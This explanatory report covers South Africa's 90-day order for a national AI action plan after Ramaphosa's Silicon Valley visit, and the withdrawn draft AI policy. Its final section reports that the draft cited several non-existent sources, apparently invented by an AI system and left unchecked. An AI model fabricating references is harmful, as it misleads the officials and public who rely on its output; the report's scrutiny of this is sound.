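# South Africa's 90-day order for a national AI action plan

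## What Ramaphosa announced after the Silicon Valley visit

On 20 November 2026, at the end of a week's working visit to Silicon Valley, President Cyril Ramaphosa ordered South Africa's government to write a national action plan for artificial intelligence (AI) within 90 days. He wants the plan to list what the state will do with and about AI, with targets and deadlines. Seven months earlier, the communications minister had withdrawn a draft national AI policy, a separate and more formal document, because its reference list contained sources that did not exist.

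Ramaphosa gave the order in San Jose, to the South Africans who had travelled with him. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, Ramaphosa told this debriefing that the country must develop "a concrete national AI action plan within the next 90 days", and named four priorities for it:

1. Government should use AI to improve public services, beginning with applications in education, healthcare, agriculture and public administration that it can introduce quickly.
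2. South Africa should attract investment in data centres and AI computing, drawing on its renewable energy, and sell computing services to other countries.
3. It should build AI capabilities of its own and widen access to advanced technologies.
4. It should prepare for the risks and disruption that AI may bring, through stronger cybersecurity, regulatory safeguards and the retraining of workers.

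A small team under the Presidency will run the work, with members from government departments, business and universities. The plan will draw on the week's meetings and on proposals from South Africans in business and research, including a ten-point plan by Andile Ngcaba, chair of the investment firm Convergence Partners. Ramaphosa intends to present the main elements in February 2027, in his annual State of the Nation Address to Parliament. *An open letter to the President* (Oosthuizen, 2026) quotes his closing appeal to "replace fragmentation with coordination, hesitation with determination, and endless discussion with implementation".

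### Plans, policies and laws

South Africa has had a coalition government since 2024, when Ramaphosa's party, the African National Congress (ANC), lost the parliamentary majority it had held since the end of apartheid. The partners call it a government of national unity. In his first State of the Nation Address under the coalition, Ramaphosa promised to use AI against crime, according to The Citizen's *Ramaphosa commits to using AI and tech to bolster crime-fighting efforts* (2025). Solly Malatsi, who heads the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, belongs to the Democratic Alliance, the second-largest party.

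The action plan belongs to the Presidency and the national AI policy to Malatsi's department, so different parties run the offices in charge of the country's two AI documents. But Malatsi did travel to California with the president while his department was redrafting the policy (Patel, 2026, *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*). Mzekandaba describes how the two documents will fit together as "unclear".

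They differ in kind as well as in ownership. A policy is a formal statement of what the government wants in some field and how it plans to achieve it. Cabinet adopts it collectively, under a section of the Constitution that lets the president and ministers develop and implement national policy. It guides departments but does not by itself create offences or penalties. A law can create them, and it binds everyone, but it must start as a bill, pass a vote in Parliament and be signed by the president. An action plan tells officials who must do what by when, and its force depends on how strongly the person who ordered it is willing to back it.

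The government has not settled what form its AI rules should take. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller of the policy institute Research ICT Africa wrote in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that officials intended an earlier framework as the first step towards either a national AI policy or an AI Act. On 18 November 2026 Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, told reporters in San Jose that officials were still discussing whether the country needed guidelines or a policy framework, the government news agency SAnews reported in *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026). The question remained open even though another department was rewriting a policy. Ntshavheni added that guidelines would not make compliance optional.

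A policy goes through a fixed and rather slow process. Mashologu, a deputy director-general in the communications department, described it to members of Parliament before the AI draft came out, according to the technology news site ITWeb. The department writes a draft, and committees of the government's "clusters", which group ministries with related work, consider it. Cabinet then decides whether to release it. If it does, the draft appears in the Government Gazette, the state's official publication, and the public has 60 days to comment. The department then revises the text, and Cabinet adopts the final version.

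Cabinet approved the draft AI policy for public comment at a meeting of 25 March 2026, combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the Gazette on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June. Malatsi withdrew it the same month. Cabinet later endorsed the withdrawal so that the department could rework the text, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*. The department still aims to finish the policy in the financial year ending in March 2027. If both are on time, the policy would come out within weeks of the action plan.

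Public comment on a policy lasts 60 days, two-thirds of the time Ramaphosa allowed for the whole action plan. His deadline is conceivable only because a plan of this kind can skip public comment and the other stages a policy goes through. The drawback is that, although the process he described includes business leaders, researchers and entrepreneurs, he announced no period in which anyone else could read a draft and object to it.

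### The visit

The Presidency presented the trip as a chance to learn and to look for money. Its spokesperson, Vincent Magwenya, briefed reporters in Pretoria on 12 November, and SAnews' *President to lead delegation to Silicon Valley* (2026) gives the programme and figures. According to the Presidency, the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud-computing companies, planned to spend about US$650 billion on AI in 2026, and venture capital investment in AI reached US$259 billion in 2025, three-quarters of it in the United States. The delegation would study how investors finance data centres and who bears the risk, and would promote Operation Vulindlela, the government's economic reform programme.

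Almost 300 people went on the visit, including business leaders, ministers, officials, start-up founders, academics, students and staff of public entities and research institutions. The Presidency listed eight ministerial portfolios: finance, international relations, science and technology, trade and industry, communications, electricity and energy, small business, and the Presidency. It divided the programme into eight tracks, including electricity supply and legal matters. Ntshavheni said there were 27 master's and doctoral students, while Ramaphosa later wrote that there were at least 30 students from universities and technical and vocational colleges.

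The mayor of Santa Clara, Lisa Gillmor, and South Africa's ambassador to the United States, Roelf Meyer, met Ramaphosa when he arrived on 14 November, eNCA's *Ramaphosa visits US to explore AI opportunities* (2026) reported. Having an ambassador in place was a sign that relations had partly recovered, since Washington had expelled an earlier one, Ebrahim Rasool, in March 2025. Two months after the expulsion, Ramaphosa met President Donald Trump to reset relations after months of diplomatic tension, and the two leaders agreed to strengthen trade, investment and technological exchange, according to The Presidency's *President Ramaphosa concludes United States of America Working Visit*. The United States nonetheless put a 30% tariff on South African goods that August. Tariff talks were still going on in late September 2025, when Ramaphosa described business ties as strong in his newsletter,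 as allAfrica's *Business Ties With the United States Strong and Expanding* (2025) reported.

The California visit continued the same approach of maintaining ties with American business whatever the state of politics. The published daily programme covered companies, investors and universities, and included no meeting with the Trump administration. The government also showed some wariness. On the day of arrival, the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley, California, United States of America* (2026) combined the search for investment with a promise to safeguard both the country's freedom to make its own policy and its "digital sovereignty", meaning national control over data and digital systems.

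Ramaphosa first addressed the delegation on Sunday 15 November, before its meetings began. SAnews' *President Ramaphosa calls for homegrown AI innovation* (2026) reports him saying that South Africa must not be merely a consumer of technologies that others control, and had to make them with its own companies and intellectual property. He complained about his own administration, saying that "the pace of technological change will not wait for the pace of our bureaucracy." He also said investors would need reliable and affordable energy, better connectivity, skills, and predictable policy from the state.

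Ramaphosa then proposed that, within 90 days of the delegation's return, the country should identify a focused set of practical initiatives to carry out. Channel Africa reported this the next morning under the headline *SA President sets three-month deadline for practical AI initiatives*. He chose the deadline on Sunday, before the delegation had met any companies. By Friday, he was asking for a national plan within the 90 days instead of a set of initiatives.

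SAnews' *Ramaphosa urges youth to shape future of technology* (2026) reports that in his Sunday address he told the students not to think that the people they would meet were more talented than they were, or to believe they had "just got a freebie". He acknowledged that AI would change some jobs and end others. He also asked for a standing structure of business, government, students and researchers to build the country's AI capabilities afterwards. The Presidency-led team he announced on Friday resembles this structure, but its description did not mention students.

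The programme for Monday 16 November was a discussion titled "Silicon Valley and the World", hosted by the news company Semafor. Tuesday's programme at Stanford University included sessions with venture capital investors and AI faculty, a public conversation with the president and a visit to a robotics laboratory. The organisers wanted the delegation to see how research becomes a product and how that process is funded. Some of the students also met students at Sacramento State University.

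On Wednesday 18 November, South Africa hosted its own event in San Jose, the South Africa and the AI Opportunity Conference. Ramaphosa told the audience that the delegation was moving "from being visitors to being hosts", according to the official text of his speech, *South African AI opportunity conference*. He had come to say what South Africa could offer Silicon Valley as well as what it hoped to get.

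Ramaphosa compared AI to the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor, each of which created industries and occupations and altered the economic balance between nations. He said AI is a general-purpose technology of comparable and perhaps greater importance, which will change how people farm, mine, manufacture, heal and teach. Countries that stand aside will therefore fall behind, he said, and South Africa and the rest of the continent were determined not to be among them. He argued for a partnership that would bring shared innovation and new economic opportunities to both sides.

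Any developing country's president could say most of this. It explains why South Africa wants AI investment more than why an investor should choose the country. The case for South Africa in particular rests on assets that Ramaphosa and his ministers listed during the week: good universities, a sophisticated financial sector, and the data centres and cloud operations that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google already have there. Speaking to reporters at the conference, Ntshavheni added the twelve official languages, which she considers an advantage in building technology for local conditions, and an AI institute that the government launched with two universities in 2022. "We're not starting from scratch," she said. She also mentioned that a committee of ministers already oversees a digital transformation roadmap, and asked how the government might revise it to include the results of the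 visit.

On Thursday 19 November the delegation visited Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and then the network equipment maker Cisco. On Friday it visited the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft. SAnews' *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026) describes the meetings. The Google visit included a workshop on AI for entrepreneurs and small businesses, with discussion of cloud investment, AI infrastructure and science. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, hosted a workshop on digital government and cybersecurity. Palo Alto Networks gave a presentation on AI and put two senior executives on stage.

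Microsoft showed the delegation figures from its own customer support, which handles about 325 million contacts a year. It said that staff using AI tools spent 12 to 16% less time on each chat case and managed 9 to 12% more cases, while the share of problems they solved on the first call rose by 31%. Microsoft was presenting to a possible customer, and its own records are well organized, but the figures show the kind of improvement Ramaphosa has in mind for government offices. He told Microsoft that South Africa was "very focused on data sovereignty" and asked it to share knowledge and train young people.

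SAnews reported no new investment, contract or training programme from any of the four companies Ramaphosa visited. It did report discussions of Google's cloud investment and of deeper cooperation with Microsoft, whose South African chief executive, Vukani Mngxati, pointed to a data centre the company opened in 2019. On this account, the commitments Ramaphosa brought home were his own. The visits may well lead to deals later, and it would be unfair to expect a company to commit to a data centre at a workshop.

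SAnews' *SA eyes R100m venture capital fund to support AI start-ups* (2026) reports that at the closing press briefing Ramaphosa spoke of "commitments that have been made by some of our own entrepreneurs" and announced a venture capital fund starting at R100 million and a credit guarantee fund for start-ups. He also promised a facility through which South Africans working in the American technology industry could contribute expertise and help to bring in investment. He said the meetings with AI developers and chip makers would inform a "world-class" national AI policy, so he evidently expects the policy to go ahead alongside the action plan. He repeated the 90-day deadline, this time for "implementable ideas" and proposals.

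### Size and cost

The delegation drew criticism before it had started work. On 15 November, the journalist Tlhabi (2026) argued in *Beyond photo ops* that a president who travels with eight ministers and a large party should explain clearly to the public why they must all be there and what the country expects to gain. She wanted AI deals that protect sovereignty, jobs, data and the public interest, and photographs with executives would not show whether South Africa had got them.

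Nzimande (2026) was harsher in *A luxurious Silicon Valley trip cannot fix what the South African government*. Nzimande counted nine ministers, one more than the Presidency listed, and contrasted the 300 travellers with the ANC's recent "historic election hammering" and the state of services at home. Two weeks later, Oosthuizen granted that the ambition was admirable but argued that the government should begin with clean audits, working wastewater systems and digital identity.

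Neither SAnews' report of the closing briefing nor its report of Cabinet's statement a week later gives the cost of the visit or how it was split between the state and the companies whose people travelled. Without that split, taxpayers can infer little about the cost to the state from the figure of 300, because a minister with staff and security costs the state a good deal more than a founder who buys her own ticket, who costs it nothing.

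The government mostly defended the visit by pointing to its purpose. Ramaphosa called it necessary because the world was on the cusp of a technological revolution. He had said at the start that partnerships, investment and practical initiatives would be the measure of its success, not the number of meetings. Ntshavheni defended the mix of people, which she said had made discussion possible across sectors. Both points are reasonable, but neither answers Tlhabi's question about why each of the ministers had to go. The official descriptions of the delegation do not mention organised labour or civil society, although job losses were among the risks Ramaphosa kept raising. He said that later delegations, to other parts of the world, should include both groups.

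### The newsletter and the Cabinet statement

On Monday 23 November, with the delegation home, Ramaphosa devoted his weekly newsletter to the trip. It differs a good deal from what he had told the delegation three days earlier. According to SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026), he confirms in the newsletter that there will be an action plan with "a set of immediate priorities", but does not mention the 90 days, the Presidency-led team, the start-up fund, the promise to report in February or the ambition to export computing services.

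The newsletter instead describes the students and young founders who went on the trip. One founder pitched an educational platform to a Google executive, and another is building a language model for African languages. An engineering student from a college in the Vaal, an industrial area south of Johannesburg, got advice on further study. Ramaphosa closed by quoting a 1906 speech in which Pixley ka Isaka Seme, later a founder of the ANC, spoke of Africa's children returning home "like arrows". The newsletter reads as an argument for having taken young people along, written for a public that had been hearing about the size of the delegation for a week.

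Ramaphosa went further on safeguards in the newsletter, though, than in his closing remarks to the delegation. In those remarks he had mentioned cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, "appropriate regulatory safeguards" and responsible use. In the newsletter he added that advanced AI systems need "independent evaluation", meaning tests by someone other than the developer, and that the law must protect privacy, intellectual property and human rights. Independent evaluation would require people and institutions able to do it, but Ramaphosa did not say who they would be or whether the action plan would provide for them.

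Cabinet gave its version on 27 November. Reading the statement, Ntshavheni said that within 90 days of the delegation's return, the plan must make clear which institutions are responsible, how start-ups will get funding, and what partnerships the government proposes for infrastructure and public services (SAnews, *Cabinet backs AI drive to boost economic growth and service delivery*, 2026). This restored the deadline, now with the coalition Cabinet's collective support. The list covers most of Ramaphosa's first two priorities and part of the third. It leaves out the fourth and does not mention cybersecurity, regulation or workers who lose their jobs. The omission may not be significant, because her list ended with "amongst others". But the officials writing the plan now have two sets of instructions, and only the president's set includes dealing with the risks.

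## The 90-day deadline and the team that must meet it

The 90 days end on Thursday 18 February 2027 if they are counted from Ramaphosa's order of Friday 20 November 2026. On 15 November, however, he had counted them from the delegation's return, as Cabinet did on 27 November. Mzekandaba reports that the delegation returned at the weekend, which means 21 or 22 November. Press reports also differed on the length of the period. On the morning of 16 November Channel Africa gave it as three months, while Patel (2026), in *'We must act fast'*, gave it as 90 days.

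| Statement | What is due | Counted from | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa, 15 November | A set of practical initiatives | The delegation's return | 19–20 February (90 days) or 21–22 February (three months) |
| Ramaphosa, 20 November | A national AI action plan | The day of the speech | 18 February |
| Cabinet, 27 November | A finished plan covering responsibilities, start-up funding and partnerships | The delegation's return | 19–20 February |

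These dates lie within four days of each other, and the difference is unlikely to matter when people judge the plan. It is less clear what should exist by then. Blade Nzimande, the science minister (a different Nzimande from the columnist who criticised the trip), asked for more than a plan when he closed the San Jose conference on 18 November. According to SAnews' *Nzimande calls for concrete AI projects following US visit* (2026), he wanted "tangible projects under implementation and concrete partnerships" within 45 to 90 days, depending on what the president decided. The 45-day mark falls on 2 January. Also on 18 November, SAnews reported, Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, described the 90 days as a benchmark for moving from discussions and commitments to implementation.

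Officials could draw up a list of projects before Christmas. Starting those projects requires budgets, contracts and, in schools and hospitals, the cooperation of the provinces that run them. In his final wording, Ramaphosa asked for a plan, but he also wanted the programme behind it to be "capable of immediate implementation". If the government publishes a good plan in February but has started no projects, he could say he had met the deadline, but critics could still quote his ministers against him.

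The 90 days include only 61 working days, because three of the 64 weekdays from Monday 23 November to 18 February are public holidays. Many officials take their summer leave between mid-December and early January, so the team will probably do most of its work in a few weeks on either side of the break.

Ramaphosa means to present the plan's main elements in the State of the Nation Address, which will probably come before the 90-day deadline. In every year from 2021 to 2026 he gave the February address on a Thursday between the 6th and the 12th, which suggests 11 February 2027, a week before the deadline. The team would then have to settle anything he wants to announce by about the end of January. He would be describing an unfinished plan, but he has promised only an outline in the speech.

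The national Budget usually follows on a Wednesday about two weeks after the address. In 2027 that would be 24 February, six days after the plan is due. That is too late for the plan to influence the Budget, because the National Treasury, South Africa's finance ministry, works out departments' allocations over the preceding months and the finance minister's speech presents the result. Unless the team gives the Treasury the plan's costs well before the deadline, the first projects will depend on money that departments already have, private contributions, or the adjustments that Parliament usually makes to the Budget late in the year. The plan could easily begin its first financial year, which starts in April, without any new public money.

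The team is unlikely to have the rewritten AI policy to work from, because Malatsi has promised a new draft only by March, as Schutters reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026).

### The team

Ramaphosa said the small team under the Presidency "must not become a structure that produces reports without results", according to Mzekandaba. He wanted it to have clear responsibilities, measurable targets, firm deadlines and "the authority to coordinate action across government". He also wanted it to find and resolve obstacles and report regularly on progress.

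By 4 December, 14 days into the 90, the government had not said who would do this. In its 27 November statement, as SAnews reported it, Cabinet named no leader or members and did not mention terms of reference, which would set out the team's task and powers. Oosthuizen, writing on 4 December, still referred to the team in the future tense. Officials may have started work without an announcement, which would be sensible given the deadline, but a hospital manager or union official with something to contribute would not know whom to write to.

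Keeping the team small will be hard. Eight ministries went to California, and each has some claim to a seat. One official from each, with a handful of business people and academics, would make a committee of a dozen or more. But officials from any ministry left out would have to follow a plan they had no part in writing.

The authority to coordinate could be weak or strong. In the weak form, the Presidency calls meetings and asks each department for a contribution, which it can already do. In the strong form, the team sets deadlines for departments and takes disputes to President Ramaphosa, who tells the minister concerned to give way. Officials on the team cannot overrule a minister, so the strong form works only if Ramaphosa makes time for these disputes. He did not say how much time he would set aside.

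The existing committee of ministers on digital transformation, which Ntshavheni mentioned in San Jose, could settle arguments that officials cannot. But she and Ramaphosa described two different bodies, and neither explained which would make the final decisions. Cabinet has left it to the plan to assign responsibilities, so the team will have to start before the government has divided up the work. The team must then recommend a division to departments that have their own people on it, and arguments over that could easily take several weeks.

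### What a spoken instruction can compel

The Constitution gives executive authority to the president, who exercises it together with the other members of Cabinet, including by coordinating the work of departments. This authority covers an order to write a plan. But under section 101, a presidential decision must be in writing if it is taken under a statute or has legal consequences, and if it concerns a function assigned to another minister, that minister must countersign it. A sentence in a speech to a delegation is neither written nor countersigned, so by itself it places no legal duty on anyone.

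The order carries weight because Ramaphosa appoints ministers and can dismiss them. In June 2025 he dismissed Andrew Whitfield, a deputy trade minister from the Democratic Alliance, a coalition partner, for travelling to the United States without his permission. The party protested and pulled out of the National Dialogue, a public consultation that Ramaphosa had launched. He can therefore discipline the Democratic Alliance's ministers, but doing so risks conflict within the coalition, and a late chapter from Malatsi's department would be a poor reason to take that risk.

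The president's instruction does not bind many of the bodies whose help the plan will need. Only Parliament can authorise spending from the national revenue fund or change a statute. Provinces run public schools and hospitals, municipalities run local services, and both have their own elected governments. Universities and companies can decline to take part. The Presidency can ask all of them to participate, and money or the prospect of a contract would help.

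If 18 February passes without a plan, nothing happens automatically. No statute requires the document, so a court would have nothing obvious to enforce. Members of Parliament could question Ramaphosa, journalists would report the delay, and he could set a new date. South Africa's coalition has missed a much firmer deadline before. In February 2025 it called off the Budget speech on the day because the parties could not agree on a value-added tax increase, and the finance minister presented a revised Budget three weeks later. The plan will probably arrive on time but leave the difficult parts for later, since Ramaphosa has tied it to a televised speech and will want something to announce.

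### Ngcaba's ten points and his AI minister

Andile Ngcaba's ten-point plan is the only outside contribution that Mzekandaba names. Ngcaba was the communications department's director-general, its most senior official, in the early years of democracy. He later went into business and now chairs two investment firms, Convergence Partners and Solcon Capital.

Neither Mzekandaba's report nor ITWeb's *Ngcaba puts R25m on the table for SA’s R100m AI fund* (2026) lists the ten points. ITWeb describes Ngcaba's proposal to Ramaphosa at a working lunch with small businesses on 18 November. He argued that computing power is among an AI company's largest costs and "burns cash quickly", and that graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run most AI models, are particularly expensive for new firms. He pointed to India's support for its start-ups and proposed that state-backed lenders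 and private companies jointly pay for computing through a fund to which he would contribute. Ramaphosa announced a fund of the same size two days later. Ngcaba evidently has the president's attention, though it is unclear whether the fund is one of the ten points or an addition to them.

On 26 April 2024, a month before the election that cost the ANC its majority, he made his other known proposal, that South Africa's next administration should have a minister of AI. He was speaking at a celebration of 30 years of information technology under democracy, hosted by the communications department, according to Mzekandaba (2024), in *Andile Ngcaba lobbies for minister of AI*. The United Arab Emirates had already appointed a minister of state for AI in 2017. Ramaphosa did not adopt the proposal when he formed the coalition Cabinet that June, and AI stayed with the communications department.

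An AI minister would solve some of the team's problems. Parliament could question one person about AI, and that person would have a department, a budget and a seat in Cabinet. But AI in hospitals would still be the responsibility of the health minister and the provinces, and computing would still depend on the minister of electricity, so the new minister would spend a good deal of time negotiating over other ministers' responsibilities. Creating the post would also mean taking work away from Malatsi, and in a coalition the parties as well as the president would have a say in that. A team in the Presidency avoids that dispute but leaves nobody in Cabinet whose main job is AI.

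Ngcaba's position is awkward, and the government should deal with that openly. He invests in technology companies, he is offering money to a fund that the plan is likely to include, and officials will use his proposals in writing the plan. None of this makes the proposals bad, and he is an obvious person to ask because he has both run the department and financed companies. But the public can weigh his advice only if the government publishes his ten points, and the same applies to suggestions from other business people on the team.

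### Two South African precedents

Ramaphosa has asked for similar advice before. In his State of the Nation Address of February 2018, he promised a commission on the "fourth industrial revolution", as people then called the spread of AI, robotics and connected devices through the economy. He appointed its members 14 months later, in April 2019. The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution had about 30 members from business, universities, labour and government. Ramaphosa chaired it, and Tshilidzi Marwala, then vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, was his deputy. The government published its recommendations in October 2020, about 18 months after the appointments.

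The commission made eight recommendations, including investment in skills, an AI institute, better infrastructure, a review of legislation, and a council in the Presidency to coordinate the rest. The institute, which Ntshavheni cited in San Jose, opened in November 2022. IT-Online has quoted Malatsi as saying that the recommendations shape South Africa's approach to AI, so the commission had some influence. But even with the president as its chair, it took more than four and a half years to get from the promise of a commission to an institute, and in 2026 Ramaphosa was again promising a body in the Presidency to coordinate AI.

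He seems to have learned from this. "Reports without results" is a fair description of what critics said about the commission, and a 90-day limit at least rules out taking two and a half years. The commission's report already found that the country lacks skills and computing power, so officials could spend their 61 working days on working out why the country has carried out so little of the earlier advice.

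Operation Vulindlela is the more encouraging model. The Presidency and the Treasury set it up in October 2020 to push through long-stalled economic reforms in electricity, water, transport, telecommunications and visas. A small unit tracks a fixed list of reforms, helps departments that are stuck, takes blockages to the president and publishes regular progress reports. The departments still carry out the reforms and keep the legal power to do so.

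Electricity shows how this works. Companies needed a licence to build a power plant larger than one megawatt, and getting one could take years, while the country suffered regular power cuts. In April 2021 the energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, proposed raising the threshold to ten megawatts. Business and reformers inside the government wanted more, and in June Ramaphosa announced that it would be 100. His announcement settled the argument, but it took effect only when Mantashe signed the legal change, which was published in August. Two years later the government had removed the threshold altogether, and private companies were building solar and wind plants on a large scale.

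The unit also helped bring about an auction of radio spectrum for mobile networks in March 2022, which raised about R14.4 billion after more than a decade of delay. It had less success with analogue television, which the government had been trying to switch off for years to free more spectrum. A court halted the switch-off days before the deadline of 31 March 2025 because many poorer households would have lost their signal. The Presidency has said that more than 90% of first-phase reforms were complete or on track, but this figure should be treated with some care because "on track" is a broad category.

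Operation Vulindlela had advantages that the AI team does not yet have. Its members knew from the start which reforms they were responsible for, and most of these were single decisions that a named minister could take. The Treasury was a full partner, so those asking for progress included those who controlled the money. The operation also had years to do its work. If Ramaphosa wants the AI team to resemble it, it might help to give the Treasury joint leadership and ask for ten decisions instead of a survey of everything AI might do.

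### How Washington and London did it

President Trump ordered an AI action plan in a written executive order on 23 January 2025. The order gave his officials 180 days, twice as long as Ramaphosa has allowed, and assigned the work to his science adviser, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser, in coordination with other senior officials. The White House took public comments from February to mid-March and received more than 10,000. It launched the plan on 23 July, 181 days after the order.

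The result, *America's AI Action Plan*, contains more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies to take on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. Olson (2025), in *Trump’s gift to Silicon Valley*, placed Trump among the AI accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The industry got much of what it had asked for.

Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the launch, covering faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and the political neutrality of models that the government buys. That autumn a federal testing centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a type of work the plan had called for. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome, which was another theme of the plan. Most of the plan's actions had no completion dates, so it is difficult to say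 what percentage the government has carried out. The White House could act on the first day because it had prepared the legal orders along with the plan. South Africa's team could likewise prepare any regulations or directives that ministers already have the power to issue.

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government asked an outsider to write its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the country's 2023 AI safety summit, wrote it with support from officials in the science department. The plan came out about five and a half months later, on 13 January 2025, and contained 50 recommendations. The government responded to each one the same day, gave dates for most, and said it would take all 50 forward.

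Some of that followed within the year. When it published the plan, the government named Culham in Oxfordshire as its first "AI growth zone", an area with easier planning permission and better access to power for data centres. It added others in north-east England and Wales during 2025. In June, five months after the recommendations, it set aside £2 billion for the plan through the ordinary budget process, in a spending review that fixes departments' budgets for several years. In July it published a strategy for public computing.

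Both governments took about twice as long as Ramaphosa has allowed, and both started with larger AI industries and more specialist staff. Clifford, like Ngcaba, was an investor advising on a field in which he had interests. But the government published his 50 recommendations and its answer to each, and South Africa could do the same with Ngcaba's ten points.

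## The national AI policy South Africa still lacks

The government has been working on a national AI policy since 2024 and is unlikely to have one before the second half of 2027. Its first step was a policy framework, a short statement of themes for a fuller policy to develop. The framework is dated August 2024, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies released it for public comment that October. The department received 32 submissions, including some from the Academy of Science of South Africa, the banking association, the City of Cape Town and the messaging company Clickatell.

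Turning the framework into a draft policy took about another year and a half. When the draft entered the Cabinet process in early 2026, *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, called this a decisive shift from principles to concrete regulation. The text published in the Gazette on 10 April was more tentative. In an explanatory note, the department described it as a work in progress and a "point of departure". The department left the wording open-ended so that industry and experts could help settle the definitions.

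### What the draft contained

The 86-page draft had six pillars:

- **Capacity and talent development:** AI in the curriculum from primary school onwards, retraining for workers, supercomputers and better rural connections.
- **AI for inclusive growth and job creation:** research centres, support for start-ups, and "sandboxes" in which small firms could test products under a regulator's supervision.
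- **Responsible governance:** cybersecurity, data protection and a code of conduct for AI professionals.
- **Ethical and inclusive AI:** rules graded by risk, tests for bias and new oversight bodies.
- **Cultural preservation and international integration:** tools for indigenous languages, and alignment with African and global standards.
- **Human-centred deployment:** human control over important decisions, explanations for the people affected, and AI in government.

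These pillars contained 14 "building blocks", each with a long list of proposals, and some of the proposals contradicted one another. The document recommended using foreign cloud providers, partly to spare local electricity supplies. Directly below, it noted "a contrary view" that this would endanger sensitive South African data, and called for local investment instead, without choosing between the two.

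The department also proposed seven new bodies:

| Body | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission (or Office) | Coordinate AI policy across government and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical standards on bias, privacy and fairness |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit AI systems and issue certificates |
| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge decisions made with AI and get redress |
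| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance research on AI safety and write guidelines |
| AI-powered monitoring centre | Track how efficiently public services are running |

Existing regulators would have kept their own fields and met in a forum coordinated by the department. The communications regulator would have dealt with AI in telecoms and broadcasting, the Information Regulator with privacy, the Competition Commission with digital markets, and the financial regulators with AI in finance. Baker McKenzie had described the model in February as having many regulators instead of a single AI regulator. The published text fits that description less clearly, because the new authority would have audited systems in every field. If a bank used AI to assess loan applicants, the financial regulators, the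 Information Regulator and the new authority could each have claimed the right to examine it, and the drafters did not explain whose decision would prevail.

The draft policy's rules drew on the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and places stricter duties on the riskier ones. South Africa would have regulated "unacceptable" risks first, then high-risk uses, then the rest. High-risk uses included systems that control water, electricity or emergency services. An organisation using AI would have had to name an official or entity answerable for it, and to tell people in plain language when a system affected them. High-stakes systems would have needed independent certification, and government systems would have had to meet a higher standard of openness than private ones.

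Much of this was still undecided. The drafters set out four general approaches, each with a different priority (ethics, flexibility, economic growth or global standards), and concluded that combining all four would be ideal. They marked both new legislation and licences for high-risk systems as an "option". They promised controls in proportion to risk, but also wrote that gender and human rights impact assessments would be mandatory for all AI systems. Read literally, that would include the software a shop uses to forecast its stock. For the most capable general-purpose models, they wrote only that the country would need further policy.

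The draft was even vaguer about money. The department proposed to fund data centres, supercomputers, research grants and start-ups, and to offer tax breaks and subsidies, but gave no amounts. The only sum in the body of the text is an unsourced forecast that AI will contribute US$19.9 trillion to the global economy by 2030. The drafters modelled the insurance superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which compensates crash victims from a fuel levy and for years has owed far more than it can pay. They did not say who would pay the equivalent levy on AI.

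The timetable placed completion of the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the timetable was published. It listed designing the new institutions and seeking funding as tasks for 2026/27.

The law firm Bowmans advised clients that the draft indicated the government's approach, and that they should begin to consider how their contracts and risk controls might need to change. The draft was withdrawn sixteen days after publication.

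### The invented references

On 24 April the news site News24 reported that the draft cited academic sources that did not exist. Experts believed an AI system had made them up. Language models sometimes do this when asked for references, and the results can look real, with plausible authors, titles and page numbers. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported "as many as six" such references. Other reports said there were at least six out of 67, or about 9%.

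Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. He said the most plausible explanation was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. He also promised "consequence management" (the South African government's term for disciplining officials) for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

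Malatsi gave his clearest account yet in September, according to Whitehead (2026) in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. The title quotes Malatsi, who by saying "we" spread the blame more widely than he had in April, when he promised to discipline the drafters and checkers. Spreading the blame is also more accurate. The law firm Michalsons noted that the draft had obtained a certificate under the government's system for assessing the social and economic impact of proposals. Officials from all five clusters of ministries had agreed to send it to Cabinet, Cabinet had approved it, and Malatsi had signed the notice that published it. Nobody at any of these stages seems to have looked up the references, although doing so would have taken only an afternoon.

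Removing the fictitious references would leave nearly every proposal in the draft unchanged. Of the 24 footnotes, 22 support definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning, one supports a planning method, and one supports a quotation on values. One footnote cites a paper on predicting Nepalese share prices for a remark about machine learning in healthcare, finance and digital markets. The later chapters, which contain the regulatory proposals and the detailed interventions, have no footnotes. This helps Malatsi's case that the department could repair the draft, but it also means that most of the proposals never had any cited evidence.

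ANC MPs who work on communications demanded that Malatsi appear before Parliament and identify the officials responsible. They said South Africans expected their government to do the work itself instead of leaving it to tools known to fabricate sources. The complaint was fair, although ANC ministers sat in the Cabinet that had approved the draft. The Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced a hearing for 26 May on the withdrawal, the next steps and the disciplinary action. By then, Mzekandaba reported, the department had placed two officials on precautionary suspension and was still investigating. A precautionary suspension applies during an inquiry and is not a penalty. It is unclear whether either official has since been penalised.

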